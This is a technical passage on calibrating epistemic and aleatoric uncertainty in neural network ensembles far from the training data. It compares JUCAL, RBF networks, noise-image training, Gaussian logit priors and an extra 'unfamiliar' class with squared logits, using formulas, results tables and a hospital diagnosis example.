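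One of the paper's illustrations has the same limitation. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and the uncorrected ensemble is overconfident beyond ±7. JUCAL widens the uncertainty there to a plausible level. But only about one draw in 400 billion falls beyond ±7, so the validation labels almost never come from that region. The correction assumes that disagreement far from the data needs the same multiplier as disagreement near it. That may be a reasonable default, but the fit doesn't test it.

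In a remark on continuing trends, Heiss and colleagues explain that the second constant, c₂, can change which corner a member goes to, whereas a temperature can only delay its approach. Take the earlier trend towards label A along a direction v, with two members whose logit differences in favour of A have slopes of 0.4 and 0.6. Both members go to the corner for A. The constant c₂ changes the slopes to 0.5 − 0.1c₂ and 0.5 + 0.1c₂. At c₂ = 3 they are 0.2 and 0.8, so both members still go to A. At c₂ = 8 they are −0.3 and 1.3, so the members go to different corners and the mutual information rises with distance instead of vanishing. Heiss and colleagues add that an intermediate value could keep epistemic uncertainty almost constant along v while it rises quickly in other directions.

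For a Gaussian slope with mean m and standard deviation s, JUCAL replaces the ratio m/s by m/(c₂s). With a ratio of 3, setting c₂ = 3 raises the share of the posterior in the second corner from 0.1% to 16%, a considerable improvement if the trend might not continue. The noise estimate at large distances becomes

expected entropy ≈ (π²/3) · φ(m/(c₂s)) · c₁ / (c₂sδ).

For a ratio of 3, tripling c₂ makes the estimate about 18 times larger, because more members have slopes near zero. For a ratio of 0, tripling c₂ cuts the estimate to a third. The estimate still falls like 1/δ for any fixed constants. So c₂ can change how the members divide among the corners, but it can't keep them out of the corners or add information about label noise.

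Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL mainly on text classification. They used fine-tuned language models for six datasets, each in a full version and a version with 10% of the training data. For each version, a greedy search assembled ensembles of 5 and 50 from the available models. The comparison method applies a single temperature to the averaged prediction. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data for the full versions (lower is better).

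| Dataset | 5, temperature | 5, JUCAL | 50, temperature | 50, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 |
| News | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 |
| SetFit (sentence pairs) | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 |
| Tweets | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 |

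With ensembles of 5, JUCAL had the lower value on all twelve versions. With ensembles of 50, it had the lower value on ten, tied on the small version of the tweets, and was 0.0002 worse on the small version of IMDB. It also reduced the number of classes needed to include the correct label 99% of the time, for instance from 2.65 to 2.23 on the full SetFit data with 50 members.

Heiss and colleagues recommend an ensemble of 5 with JUCAL as a lower-compute substitute for a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. The small ensemble had better negative log-likelihood on four of the six full datasets but only one of the six reduced ones, so the advice suits large training sets better. Not all of JUCAL's gain comes from c₂, since applying a temperature to each member before averaging, without c₂, was the second-best method overall.

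These results are good evidence that JUCAL improves averaged predictions on familiar texts, but the experiments did not test noise estimates at far inputs. The test texts came from the same datasets as the validation texts, and a text has no scale factor to increase. Each text also had only one label, and the negative log-likelihood depends only on the averaged prediction. Heiss and colleagues mention another calibration method, by Ahdritz and colleagues, with provable guarantees for the split into noise and ignorance, but it needs several labels for each training input. A hospital could collect these by having several doctors diagnose the same records, though only for the kinds of record it already has.

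### Logits that return to a fixed value

The logits need not grow at all. A radial basis function (RBF) network replaces ReLU units with bumps centred on the N training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

The constant γ sets the width of the bumps, and α_kl is the weight of bump l for class k. Far from every training point all the bumps are close to zero, and so are all the logits. Hein and colleagues proved how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let α be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K if

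r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( α / ln(1 + Kε) ).

This holds because no bump is higher than exp(−γr²), so no two logits can differ by more than α exp(−γr²). The condition makes this difference at most ln(1 + Kε), so no probability can move by more than ε. For three classes with γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.85 is enough. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases that distance only to 3.57.

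This is the averaged prediction one would want from a model with no information about the input. But suppose the hospital trains five RBF networks, or samples many from a posterior over the weights. Far from the data, each gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the expected entropy is 1.10 nats and the mutual information is zero. Read literally, these values mean that the three diseases are equally likely among such patients and that more labelled patients would not help. This is the reverse of the mistake with ReLU networks. If all patients with these values in fact have disease B, a few labels would show it, and the hospital would have bought a new test unnecessarily.

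Training on noise images has a similar effect within a limited range. Half of each training batch in Hein and colleagues' method consists of noise images. The algorithm searches near each one for the pixel values at which the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. Hein and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on noise they had altered to raise confidence. Average confidence was 0.112 for networks trained with the search and 0.985 for networks trained on noise images without it. Both had about the same test error as networks trained the ordinary way.

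The trained networks gave ordinary noise images a confidence of 0.100, which with ten classes is the centre of the simplex. An ensemble of such networks would therefore assign these images maximal label noise and no ignorance. Because they are still ReLU networks, multiplying the pixel values by a large enough factor would move the members' predictions to the corners, and the estimated label noise would fall from its maximum to zero even though nobody had learned anything about the labels.

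### How much spread expresses ignorance of the noise

To express ignorance of the noise, the members have to disagree about how noisy the label is. Some should be near the centre of the simplex, some near the corners and others in between. With two classes, whether they do so depends on the spread of the logit difference z. Suppose z is Gaussian with mean zero, so that the averaged prediction is always 50%:

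| Standard deviation of z | Middle 90% of members | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.692 | 0.001 | The label is a coin toss |
| 1.8 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.487 | 0.206 | Any amount of noise is possible |
| 100 | practically 0 to 1 | 0.013 | 0.680 | The label has almost no noise |

The value 1.8 comes from the standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. If z follows that distribution, σ(z) is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. If z is instead Gaussian with the same standard deviation, σ(z) is close to uniform. For comparison, an exactly uniform σ(z) would give 0.500 and 0.193 in the two entropy columns.

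A ReLU posterior with a mean slope of zero and a standard deviation of 1 matches each of the three rows in turn, at δ = 0.1, 1.8 and 100. It represents ignorance of the noise well at only one distance, and beyond that its mass shifts to the corners. With the infinite-feature extension, this shift happens at a shorter distance. The posterior can represent ignorance at every large distance only if its spread stops growing.

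A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel can do this, although RBF networks cannot. Far from the data, the process returns to its prior, and the modeller can set that prior's standard deviation to 1.8 for the logit difference. Density-based evidential networks also do this, by returning to a chosen Dirichlet.

The expected entropy of 0.49 nats in the middle row is still not a measurement of noise. Similarly, Heiss and colleagues say of one of their own plots that where epistemic uncertainty is high, the noise could be high or low, and averaging over the possibilities can give quite a high estimate. A modeller who thought clean labels more likely would choose a wider prior and get a lower number. The members' predictions would then reflect that belief, which may be well founded but would not come from the training data.

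The choice is harder with more classes. If each logit is the logarithm of an independent exponential random variable, the distribution over the simplex is uniform, and the difference between any two logits again has a standard deviation of 1.81. Gaussian logits with the same spread are a good substitute for two classes but not for many. With a thousand classes, they give a mutual information of about 0.8 nats, roughly twice the 0.42 nats of the uniform distribution. With that many classes, the uniform distribution over the simplex also implies very noisy labels, so it is hardly a neutral choice.

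### An extra class, and declining to answer

Instead of producing class probabilities for a strange record, a classifier can flag it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a class for unfamiliar inputs to a single ordinary network. If G(x) is the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer, the logit of the extra class is

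z_extra = w · G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each entry separately and all the weights in w are positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most like δ, while this one grows like δ². Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, under a mild condition on the hidden layers, the extra class eventually has the highest probability for almost every input.

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the data the extra class overtakes the others. In the earlier single network, disease B leads far away with a logit of 0.5δ + 0.2. If the extra class has a logit of 0.01δ² − 5, it overtakes B only at δ ≈ 59. At δ = 10, which corresponds to the laboratory's unit error, the extra class's probability is below 0.01%, so the garbled record would go through unnoticed. With a logit of 0.1δ² − 5, its probability at δ = 10 would be 38%. The distance therefore depends on the extra class's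 weights, which Rashid and colleagues train on a separate collection of 300,000 assorted images, all labelled as the extra class.

The tests of the method used five image datasets. The far inputs were uniform noise, either multiplied by 10,000 or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The far column is for CIFAR-10 with the multiplied noise.

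| Method | Far inputs | Ordinary unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Density of the hidden features | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Extra class with a squared logit | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |

With the squared logit, the network rejected every far input on every dataset, and its results on ordinary unfamiliar images were about as good as those of an extra class without the square. With the ordinary logit, it accepted an average of 20.0% of far inputs over five training runs, with an error bar of 20.0, which is what we would see if four runs rejected every far input and one accepted them all. This fits the straight-line theory, in which an ordinary logit for the extra class is the largest far from the data only if its slope happens to be the steepest.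 Squaring the logit removes that dependence on chance. The good results on ordinary images presumably come from the additional training images, since both versions of the extra class used them.

The extra class does not correct the diseases' probabilities relative to one another. If a doctor wants a diagnosis anyway and divides the three disease probabilities by their sum, the extra class cancels out and leaves the original softmax output, which at δ = 100 gives B a probability within 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. The entropy over all four classes goes to zero as the extra class's probability approaches 1, just as it does for an easy patient, so the hospital's software has to check which class is most probable.

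The best response to the garbled record is to give no diagnosis or noise estimate and to ask where the numbers came from. Hein and colleagues' objection to declining when confidence is low does not apply here, because the extra class grows stronger with distance. A density estimate, or a check that each blood value lies within the range of the training data, could trigger the same response. The range check would have caught the unit error without a neural network, though it would miss an unusual combination of normal values.

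The table compares the corrections at inputs far from the training data. The entries for RBF logits and for a fixed spread assume that the logits have no constant terms favouring one class.

| Correction | Averaged prediction far away | Noise estimate far away |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Less certain if members divide among corners | Falls to zero whatever the labels are like |
| Infinite-feature extension | Tends to equal probabilities | Falls to zero faster |
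| JUCAL | Less certain if c₂ makes some slopes change sign | Falls to zero for any fixed constants |
| Training on noise images | Cautious up to some distance, then certain | Near its maximum, then zero |
| RBF network | Equal probabilities | At its maximum whatever the labels are like |
| Gaussian logits with a fixed spread | Equal probabilities | Set by the modeller's prior |
| Density-based evidential network | Returns to the prior | Set by the modeller's prior |
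| Extra class with a squared logit | Goes to the extra class | None for the original classes, so decline to answer |
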